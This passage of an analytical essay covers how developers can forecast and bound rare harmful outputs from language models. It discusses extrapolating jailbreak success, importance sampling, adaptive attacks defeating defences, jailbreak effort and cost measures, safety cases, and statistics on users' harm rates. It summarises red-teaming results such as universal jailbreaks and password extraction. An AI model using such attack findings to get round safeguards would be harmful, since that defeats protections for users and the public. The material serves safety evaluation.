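The score rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that the share S(ψ) of prompts above a given score often falls exponentially in the far tail. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 prompts, they pair the highest score with a share of 1/1,000, the next with 2/1,000, and so on. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability:

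ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 1.7%.

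In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 simulated attacks for each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models they were made from. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would write one specific sentence containing dangerous information, which they could calculate without sampling replies.

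The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The main method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

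For a deployment limit, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer that compared the raw forecast with a limit would therefore often think its model was safer than it was, so it would need to add a margin.

A smaller test used a more realistic measure of harm. The team sampled 100 to 500 complete replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each reply for a key word from the dangerous instructions. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would draw replies containing the key word more than half the time.

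Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all n prompts, taking one reply to each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, that chance is 63%. A limit based only on the worst prompt would miss this risk.

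All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, and the team did not study changes in traffic.

### When the forecast fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed the errors of this method mathematically. When the tail follows the assumed line, the forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer error. But it can be far too low if a small set of prompts causes failures much more often than the rest and the test happens to miss them.

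They demonstrated this with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult attacks, and a few were much stronger ones that the researchers had optimised by computer. In one example, the line fitted to the test prompts predicted that the worst of about 2,000 new prompts would extract the password 35% of the time, but the true figure was 93%. Users could likewise include a small group with much higher harm rates than the rest. Model C's high-rate users make up 0.5% of the total, and a sample of 100 people would miss them all 61% of the time.

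Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its failures follow a predictable line. This made forecasts far more accurate in their small experiments. But a model's failures can be predictable without being rare, so the developer would still need a limit on the forecast.

A developer could also estimate the shape of the tail from the data instead of assuming it. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on the toxicity of models' replies to ordinary prompts. The usual measure of shape is the tail index ξ, which is zero for an exponential tail and higher for a heavier one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009, about one-thirtieth as large.

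To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two models' indices, each model needs at least this many observations beyond the threshold:

15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' tail indices, when both are near zero, takes 1,570 observations above the threshold for each model. If the threshold were the 99th percentile of users' harm rates, only 1% of users would exceed it, so the developer would need 157,000 users for each model.

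Zhou also found that the scale of the scores could make tails look heavy when they weren't. The toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1, and many of the worst ones were just below it. On this scale the tails looked heavy, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and used a higher threshold, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. Users' harm rates can't exceed 100%, so their tails could look misleadingly heavy for the same reason.

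### Measuring rare outputs from one prompt

Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities requires good estimates of them, and sampling one reply per prompt gives almost no information about rare failures. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, it will look harmless in 99.9% of tests that sample a single reply.

Such tests can also miss differences between models. In the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did equally well on one reply per request. Over 10,000 replies, Llama answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 63.9% for Qwen. Even 10,000 replies leave much uncertainty about the true probability of a harmful reply. If ten of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

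To get better estimates from fewer replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as only one-thousandth of a harmful reply. With k samples x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

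(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × (original model's probability of xᵢ)/(altered model's probability of xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. On average, this gives the original model's true rate.

The team made the altered model by adding a fixed pattern to the original's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They derived the pattern from the difference between the original's average activations on harmful and harmless examples. If the altered model is too unlike the original, a few replies get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. To limit this, the team blended the two models' word choices and could switch back to the original partway through a reply. They used 10% of the requests to choose the best settings.

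The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary replies would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers don't. The team tested it only on small models, with single exchanges and no written reasoning.

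Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, using blends that did so frequently, then extrapolated the rates to the original model. Among requests that the original had refused 100 times, they tried to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than a basic form of importance sampling. This is a test of ranking, so it doesn't establish that the estimated rates would be accurate enough for a fixed limit.

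### Rewording and unseen prompts

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be of little use for predicting the risk from other wordings of the same request. In the rewording test described earlier, Angell and colleagues used 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and the chance of a harmful reply often varied between versions by several orders of magnitude. For the question about xenophobic attitudes, the most dangerous rewording raised the probability of a harmful reply from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

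These are the worst of 25 versions, but they also raise the average. Even if the other 24 versions were perfectly safe, Llama's average probability over all 25 would be about 1.1%, more than 80,000 times its probability for the original wording. A developer that tests one wording per topic could therefore badly underestimate users' harm rates.

Testing many wordings makes prediction possible. Angell and colleagues pooled all 7,725 rewrites and put 30% in a test set and the rest in a set that stood for deployment. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the predicted chance that at least one of n new prompts will exceed t is

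1 − F(t)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of test prompts are above t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be too. The predictions agreed well with the results for the unseen prompts.

This was a fairly easy test. The team split the rewrites at random, so most requests would have had versions in both sets, whereas a real deployment would also include new topics. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, while Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments up to 900 times the size of theirs.

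### From prompts to users

Jones et al. and Angell et al. rank prompts without linking them to the people who send them. With one prompt per conversation, a user's expected harm rate is the average elicitation probability of that user's prompts. To calculate it, a developer would have to sample users, keep each user's prompts together, and estimate a probability for every prompt. This would help with a problem in quantile regression, which is that most users have an observed rate of exactly zero. A user with ten harmless conversations would instead have a small positive expected rate, which the developer could distinguish from other users' rates.

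Measuring one group would take a lot of computation, about 15 million replies for 299 users with 100 prompts each and 500 samples per prompt. The developer could probably use fewer samples per prompt, because sampling errors partly cancel when averaged across each user's prompts. Longer conversations are harder to sample, since a user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's side, which would make the estimate depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

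The developer could then calculate expected shortfall over users' rates, or fit a line to the highest of them. No published study appears to have tested whether such a line would hold. Averaging would remove much of the variation between prompts if all users sent a similar mixture. But if some people often ask about risky topics, or phrase their questions in ways the model handles badly, their rates would stay high however many prompts the developer averaged.

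## The case for adversarial testing instead of user statistics

Percentiles and expected shortfall summarize harm rates across a population of users. Security researchers object that someone set on misusing the model doesn't behave like a random member of that population. They can read a refusal, change the request and try again for as long as it seems worthwhile. The relevant measure is the best result they can get for a given effort, however often they fail.

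A user's harm rate is a poor measure of that result. Someone who gets 999 refusals and then gets working instructions for a weapon in the thousandth conversation has a harm rate of 0.1%, the same as every user of model A in the earlier example.

The 99th percentile of users' harm rates is also the wrong measure for catastrophic harms, because very few users may cause them. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are trying to make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Even if all 100 succeed, the 99th percentile might not change, and expected shortfall at 99% (the mean harm rate among the worst 1% of users) would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. A separate limit for would-be weapon makers would be pointless, since a developer that could recognise them could ban them.

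*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, who knows how it works and adapts to it. Adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Prompts saved from old attacks are therefore a poor guide to new ones, and a percentile fitted to past users may stop holding once users adapt.

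### Effort as a measure

Taken literally, a worst-case test checks only whether a model's safeguards can be broken. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. These are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. All of these systems would fail the test, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether new safeguards had helped.

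Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst et al., 1993) points out that time is a poor measure for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. The paper proposes measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time and skill. A system's security would then be the average effort needed to breach it, or the probability that it withstands an attack of a given effort. The paper treats the effort that attackers actually make as a separate question, since it depends on the attackers and their circumstances.

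AISI measures the effort of finding a jailbreak by how long it takes experts. In two tests six months apart, its testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make a leading model help with biological misuse. In the first, they found one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second, on a newer system, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. But jailbreaks were often much easier to find for topics other than biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. This is a reason to set limits by category, whether on effort or on harm rates.

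*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Researchers ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four models, then calculated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find an attack that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested. The researchers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who does little beyond running the tools. Expert attackers could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

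*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by the computation an attack uses. In its example, a test that allows ten attempts scores two models as equally unsafe, even though one complies with a harmful request immediately and the other only on the tenth attempt. In the paper's experiments, one automated attack succeeded within ten attempts on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 97% of requests to a larger version. Reaching a 50% success rate took 2.5 times as much computation with the larger model. But larger models use more computation for every reply, so part of that gap is not due to better safeguards.

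Test results also depend on which attack is used. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. With the extra training, one attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but another's rose from 36% to 67%. An attacker would probably choose whichever of the three tested attacks needed the least computation, and the computation that attack needed to reach a 50% success rate rose by only 16%.

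Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. They think a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the defender should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Their standard is more useful for comparing models, at least while testers can break every model they examine.

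### From testers' effort to expected harm

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know more than that a jailbreak takes seven hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn testers' effort into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model lacks dangerous capabilities, that alone can support the argument, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical model that has dangerous capabilities, so the argument has to rest on its safeguards.

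In one example, experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and with any wording, while the developer records how long each tester takes. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds a separate team's estimate of the delay each ban would have caused. The testers earn large bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

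The developer then estimates the yearly harm from people with little expertise who attempt a large-scale attack:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The developer calculates this figure for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the harm the release adds, and it has to stay below a threshold.

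Safeguards enter the formula by slowing attackers down. If someone could make Q useful requests a day without safeguards, r requests would take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

The same progress takes longer, and some people give up before they get there.

For example, suppose there are 50 attempts a year and a person who finishes the necessary work has a 10% chance of success. With a model that has no safeguards, the work takes 30 days at three requests a day. Safeguards add 60 days, and working without any model takes 120 days.

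| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 20% | 1 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 2% | 0.1 |

Releasing the safeguarded model adds 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. The developer multiplies this rate by the damage from each success. The result is still an average, much like the earlier formula for total harm, but the developer estimates the effect of the safeguards from tests by skilled testers rather than from ordinary traffic.

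The result is sensitive to guesses about attackers. If the share of attempts lasting 90 days were 4% instead of 2%, the added harm would triple. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would create false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

Testing continues after release because someone may find and share a universal jailbreak. In the invented example, a jailbreak that took no time to use would raise the added harm from 0.05 to 0.95 successes a year. The rise would be gradual, since each attempt takes weeks. In a simulation with illustrative settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month. A month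 would be too slow for harms that need only a few requests or a few days of help, and Clymer and colleagues don't resolve those cases.

A safety case also covers only the safeguards that the developer tested. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because safeguards can differ between platforms and types of customer.

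### Bounds over a stated set of attacks

A compromise is to define a population of attacks and put a statistical bound on how often they succeed. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* for 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological agents or cybercrime. For each goal, they assembled 100 related questions and defined four rules for randomly drawing conversations from them. One rule chose the next question based on whether the model had refused the last one.

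They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and rule. GPT-4o judged whether any reply gave away the dangerous information, and the team used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. If k of m conversations fail, the upper end of the interval is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance:

Σ C(m, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ = 0.025, with j running from 0 to k

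C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations out of m. With no failures, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/m), which is 7.1% for 50 conversations.

The table shows the median lower and upper ends of the intervals for three of the models, all now old. Each range covers the four rules.

| Model | Chemical and biological: lower end | Chemical and biological: upper end | Cybercrime: lower end | Cybercrime: upper end |
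|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–1.3% | 10.6–16.5% | 0–0.1% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 2.8–19.5% | 20.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–55.4% | 48.8–82.1% | 47.2–72.1% | 75.3–93.5% |

These intervals are narrow enough to separate DeepSeek-R1 from Nova Premier. Wang and colleagues argue that a search for one catastrophic conversation could not separate them, because it would eventually succeed against any model.

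The bounds cover every conversation that a rule could produce, including those nobody sampled, so they can reveal risks that a fixed list of questions misses. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound was more than five percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 157 of 160 cases. That comparison is rough, partly because a conversation with several questions gives the model more chances to fail. When the researchers compared the bounds with a fixed set of longer conversations, the number of such cases fell to 22.

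For catastrophic harms, an upper bound of 7.1% is far too loose. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound stays at zero until a sample contains a harmful output. When failures are rare, the interval therefore doesn't show whether a model never fails or fails occasionally.

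The bounds also don't cover attacks from outside the stated population. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same method to bound the share of attacks that a safety filter misses, and assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Someone who studies the filter and invents a new attack breaks that assumption. Wang and colleagues' study doesn't test for this either, because even its rule that responds to refusals is limited to the same 100 questions, and a real attacker can write new ones.

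A low average failure rate also doesn't rule out an attack that works reliably. If one conversation in 1,000 always draws out the instructions and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that conversation can reuse it and succeed every time.

### How far a few testers can stand in for attackers

Measuring the effort needed to get past the safeguards brings back the problem of small samples. Suppose one person in 1,000 would find a way within an hour. A team of ten testers has only a 1% chance of including such a person, but 10,000 outsiders who try would include about ten. If any of them publishes the method, everyone else can use it.

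Even the average effort is uncertain when it is estimated from a few attempts. Suppose the time to find a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times. If the only attempt takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 2 to 277 hours. Under this model, chance alone is unlikely to explain AISI's fortyfold difference between two systems, but it could easily explain a twofold difference.

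Clymer and colleagues deal with this partly by requiring testers who are more competent on average than the individual novices they stand in for. They also let testing continue after release and suggest opening it to the public through a reward scheme. These steps make the developer less likely to underestimate the risk, but it still needs expert judgement to decide whether its testers are good enough.

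### Harm without an attacker

Much of the harm discussed in earlier sections occurs without anyone trying to defeat a safeguard. A person with an eating disorder who asks for fasting advice isn't attempting a jailbreak, so the difficulty of jailbreaking the model doesn't affect the answer they get. AISI reports that more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Some of them may get harmful replies even from a model that experts need days to jailbreak.

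Littlewood and colleagues similarly distinguished accidental security breaches from intentional ones. They thought ordinary reliability statistics could handle accidental breaches, and proposed measuring the attacker's effort only for intentional ones. By the same reasoning, user statistics suit harms that arise in ordinary use, and adversarial testing suits deliberate misuse. A test team could spend months attacking model C without discovering the small group of users it serves so badly.

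## Whether user rates can be measured and treated as independent

A developer can use user statistics to find a badly served minority that adversarial testers would miss, but only if it can measure users' harm rates. It has to estimate each user's underlying rate from a count of harmful conversations, which also depends on chance and on the grader. The counts are per account, and one person may have many accounts.

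### Chance in observed rates

In the invented model A, every user has an underlying harm rate of 0.1% and 100 conversations a month. If conversations are independent, the chance that a user has exactly k harmful ones follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

By this formula, 90.48% of users have no harmful conversations, 9.06% have one and 0.46% have more. The 99th percentile therefore falls among the users with one harmful conversation, whose observed rate is 1%, ten times the true figure.

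Sampling more users wouldn't help, because the observed percentile would still be 1% even with a billion users. Collecting more conversations from each user helps, but slowly.

| Conversations per user | Harmful conversations at the 99th percentile | Observed 99th percentile (true figure 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 124 | 0.124% |

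The size of the error depends on the model. With 100 conversations per user, model B's observed 99th percentile is 4%, close to its true value of 4.51%, but model C's is 1%, a hundred times its true value of 0.01%. A limit of 0.5% on the observed percentile would therefore block A, B and C, although the true percentiles of A and C are well below the limit.

### Estimating the underlying rates

The simplest fix is to include only users with many conversations, but heavy users differ from light ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for up to six months. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people who used it on ten days or fewer, but 8.9% among those who used it on at least 26 days. For travel, the shares were 3.2% and 1.2%. Heavy users already behaved differently early on, so a percentile based on them may not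 apply to everyone else.

A developer could instead combine several months of each user's conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people's tasks and writing style changed little over time, which is some reason to expect stable harm rates, though they did not study harm. Even with a year of model A's conversations, or 1,200 per user, the observed percentile would be 0.33%, more than three times the true figure.

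Statistical models can remove some of the noise without more data. If each user has t conversations, then

variance of observed rates = variance of underlying rates + (average of r(1 − r))/t

where r is a user's underlying rate. The last term is the contribution of chance, which the developer can estimate and subtract.

The beta-binomial model also assumes that underlying rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The chance that a user has k harmful conversations is then

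P(k) = C(t, k) × B(k + a, t − k + b)/B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The developer chooses a and b to fit the observed counts, then reads the 99th percentile off the fitted beta distribution. It should not use the percentile of the model's estimates for individual users. Those estimates lie closer to the average than the true rates do, so their 99th percentile would usually be too low.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of rates. The last column below gives the 99th percentile of a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as each model's underlying rates.

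| Model | True 99th percentile | Observed, with 100 conversations per user | From a matching beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 4.51% | 4% | 2.7% |
| C | 0.01% | 1% | 1.9% |

The beta distribution is right for A but does worse than the raw figures for B and C. Each of those models has two distinct groups of users, and a beta curve spreads the high-rate group over lower and higher rates.

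The developer can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution of users' harm rates. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that this distribution can be recovered even when there is too little data to estimate any one user's rate, r. With two conversations per user, for instance, the share of users for whom both are harmful equals the average of r². With t conversations per user, the developer can learn the averages of r, r² and so on up to rᵗ.

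Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied a method that searches all possible distributions for the one that makes the observed counts most likely. If user i has Xᵢ harmful conversations, it chooses the distribution Q that maximises

Σ log ∫ C(t, Xᵢ) r^Xᵢ (1 − r)^(t − Xᵢ) dQ(r)

This method uses all the counts, so it can distinguish model A from model C even though their observed 99th percentiles are equal. Among a million users of model A, about 4 would have four or more harmful conversations, compared with about 5,000 for model C.

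Vinayak and colleagues measured error as the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles. When there are few conversations per user, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t for the raw rates and 1/t for their method, where t is the number of conversations per user. But every method has an expected error of more than 1/(4t) for some distribution of user rates, however many users there are. With 100 conversations per user, this bound is 0.25 percentage points, more than twice the mean rate of models A, B and C.

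This is a worst case, and rates near zero may be easier to estimate. However, a small average error across all quantiles can hide a large error in the tail. An average error of 0.01 percentage points could come from an error of one percentage point confined to the top 1% of users.

### Noise in a quantile regression

Random error in the outcome biases the coefficients of a quantile regression, as Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*. In ordinary regression, it only makes them less precise. The error spreads out the observed outcomes, which pushes high percentiles up. It also tends to hide differences between groups.

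Suppose that adults and teenagers both have an average harm rate of 5%, and that rates in each group are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one percentage point for adults and two for teenagers. The 99th percentiles are then 7.3% for adults and 9.7% for teenagers. If measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of two points, the measured percentiles are 10.2% and 11.6%. Both are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 2.3 points to 1.4.

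The 2019 working-paper version includes simulations with 100,000 observations each. One coefficient had a true value of 2.46 at the 90th percentile and 1.11 at the 10th. With the larger of two amounts of noise, quantile regression gave average estimates of about 2.11 and 1.37, so it understated the difference between the two percentiles by more than 40%. The estimate at the median was nearly right.

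Hausman and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating its distribution together with the coefficients. For each observation, their method calculates the probability that a large gap from the fitted line is due to noise and not to the person's true rank. They applied it to American wages, which people often misreport in surveys. In the data for 2000, ordinary quantile regression suggested that education raised wages about twice as much at the top of the wage distribution as elsewhere. The corrected ratio was more than three.

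A developer would need to change the method before using it on harm rates. The method assumes that the noise is independent of the true outcome and the features, but the noise in a user's observed rate has variance r(1 − r)/t, which depends on both the rate r and the amount of use t. It also needs at least one continuous feature, such as length of use. The developer has one advantage over economists, which is that it knows the form of the noise because it knows how many conversations each user had. But there is little earlier work to draw on, and *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (2026) describes errors in the outcome as still relatively understudied.

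### Grader errors in the tail

More conversations per user reduce chance variation, but they don't correct a grader's mistakes. If the grader misses a share m of harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a user's measured rate tends towards

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

A grader that catches every harmful conversation but wrongly flags 0.1% of model A's harmless ones doubles the measured mean and raises the observed 99th percentile from 1% to 2%.

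Grading errors distort a high percentile more when they are concentrated among particular users. Suppose 2% of users write crime fiction and the grader wrongly flags 5% of their conversations. Even if the model never produces anything harmful, the measured mean harm rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the 99th percentile rises to about 5%. Missing harmful replies is more dangerous than wrongly flagging harmless ones. If the grader misses nine in ten harmful replies in one language, everyone who writes in that language will appear to have a tenth of their true harm rate, and setting a separate limit for that group won't reveal the problem.

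Graders do differ in this uneven way. In *SHARECHAT* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity graders on conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. The classifier Detoxify gave Claude's replies a toxicity rate of 6.4%, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave them 3.1%. For Perplexity's replies, Detoxify gave the lower rate, 0.5% compared with 1.8%. Halving Detoxify's rates would therefore bring the graders close to agreement on Claude but move them further apart on Perplexity. Part of the difference between the graders may come from language, since the team ran Detoxify only on languages it supports.

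### Combining trusted and cheap labels

Clinicians or other experts can grade a few users' conversations, and an automatic grader can cover far more. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) combines both sets of grades to estimate percentiles, expected shortfall and other measures built from quantiles.

The developer first calculates the measure from cheap labels on a large sample. It then uses a small sample with both kinds of label to correct the result:

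estimate = λ × (cheap, large sample) + (trusted, small sample) − λ × (cheap, small sample)

Suppose the cheap grader gives an expected shortfall of 11% for 10,000 users. For a separate 500 users, it gives 12% and experts give 9%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 11 + 9 − 12 = 8%. The cheap grader was three points too high on the small sample, so the method subtracts three points from its result for the large sample.

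The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the cheap grader. At zero, the method ignores the cheap labels altogether. Deng and colleagues choose the value that minimises the estimate's variance. In large samples, this cuts the variance by a share

c²/(1 + n/N)

compared with using trusted labels alone. Here n is the size of the small sample, N is the size of the large one, and c is the correlation between the estimates that the two graders would give on the same sample. In the example, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 61% and the standard error by 38%. A useless cheap grader would get a weight near zero and do little harm.

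Deng and colleagues tested the method by estimating the average toxicity of the most toxic 25% of each language model's responses. Eight models responded to prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B produced the trusted toxicity scores, from 0 to 1, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B produced scores that took less compute. Each of the 1,000 trials combined a small set of trusted scores with 2,000 from the smaller model.

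The paper shows detailed results for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. For that model, the combined estimates had smaller errors than estimates from trusted scores alone, and estimates from cheap scores alone were far worse. The combined method also ranked the eight models more accurately. It generally helped most when the two graders' scores for a model agreed closely.

The experiment supports using cheap graders to compare models, but it leaves three difficulties for a limit on users' harm rates. First, its trusted grader was another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, so any mistakes that model made remained in the results. Second, each observation was a single response. To measure users' harm rates, a developer would have to treat each user as one observation and grade all of that user's conversations. With 500 users and 100 conversations each, experts would have to read 50,000 conversations.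 Third, the experiment looked at the worst 25% of responses, while a limit at the 99th percentile depends on the worst 1% of users. The confidence intervals rely on large samples, and only about five of 500 users are above the 99th percentile.

The method does not remove chance variation either. Even a perfect grader would give model A an observed 99th percentile of 1%.

### The effective number of users

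Most of the sample sizes given so far assume that users are independent, but several things can make them less so. One person may supply many records, for instance one for each prompt category. Many people may copy the same prompt from a website, so their results all depend on how the model handles it. One person may run many accounts, and a group may coordinate its accounts for a shared purpose.

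Suppose a developer has data on 10,000 accounts in 200 groups of 50. Accounts in different groups are independent. Within a group, the correlation between any two accounts exceeding the 99th percentile is 0.3. If one account exceeds it, each of the other 49 then has about a 31% chance of doing so, instead of 1%.

For groups of m accounts with correlation ρ, the variance of the share above the percentile is larger than it would be for independent accounts by a factor of

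1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect here is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The data carry about as much information as 10,000/15.7 = 637 independent accounts, and the standard error is about four times (√15.7) what it would be if all 10,000 were independent. Only about six of those 637 would lie above the 99th percentile, too few for the usual regression theory to apply.

Dependence between users also weakens checks after release. If a forecast 99th percentile is correct, we would expect 100 of 10,000 users to exceed it. If the users are independent, the standard error of that count is ten, so finding 150 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. With these groups the standard error is 39, so 150 would be unremarkable.

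Dependence matters less if the developer draws a small random sample from a large service. If 100 million accounts form groups of 50, a sample of 299 has only about a 2% chance of including two from the same group. Dependence matters again when the sample contains whole groups, as it would if the developer graded every account in a small cell and used the results to predict how future users will behave.

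Internet companies have met this problem in data with many records per person. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics*, studied the 50th and 90th percentiles of page loading times at LinkedIn. Members with slow phones or connections tend to have many slow page loads. Treating page loads as independent typically made the estimated standard deviation of a percentile 74% too low. With an error of that size, a difference that seemed to have a 5% chance of arising by accident really had a 61% chance.

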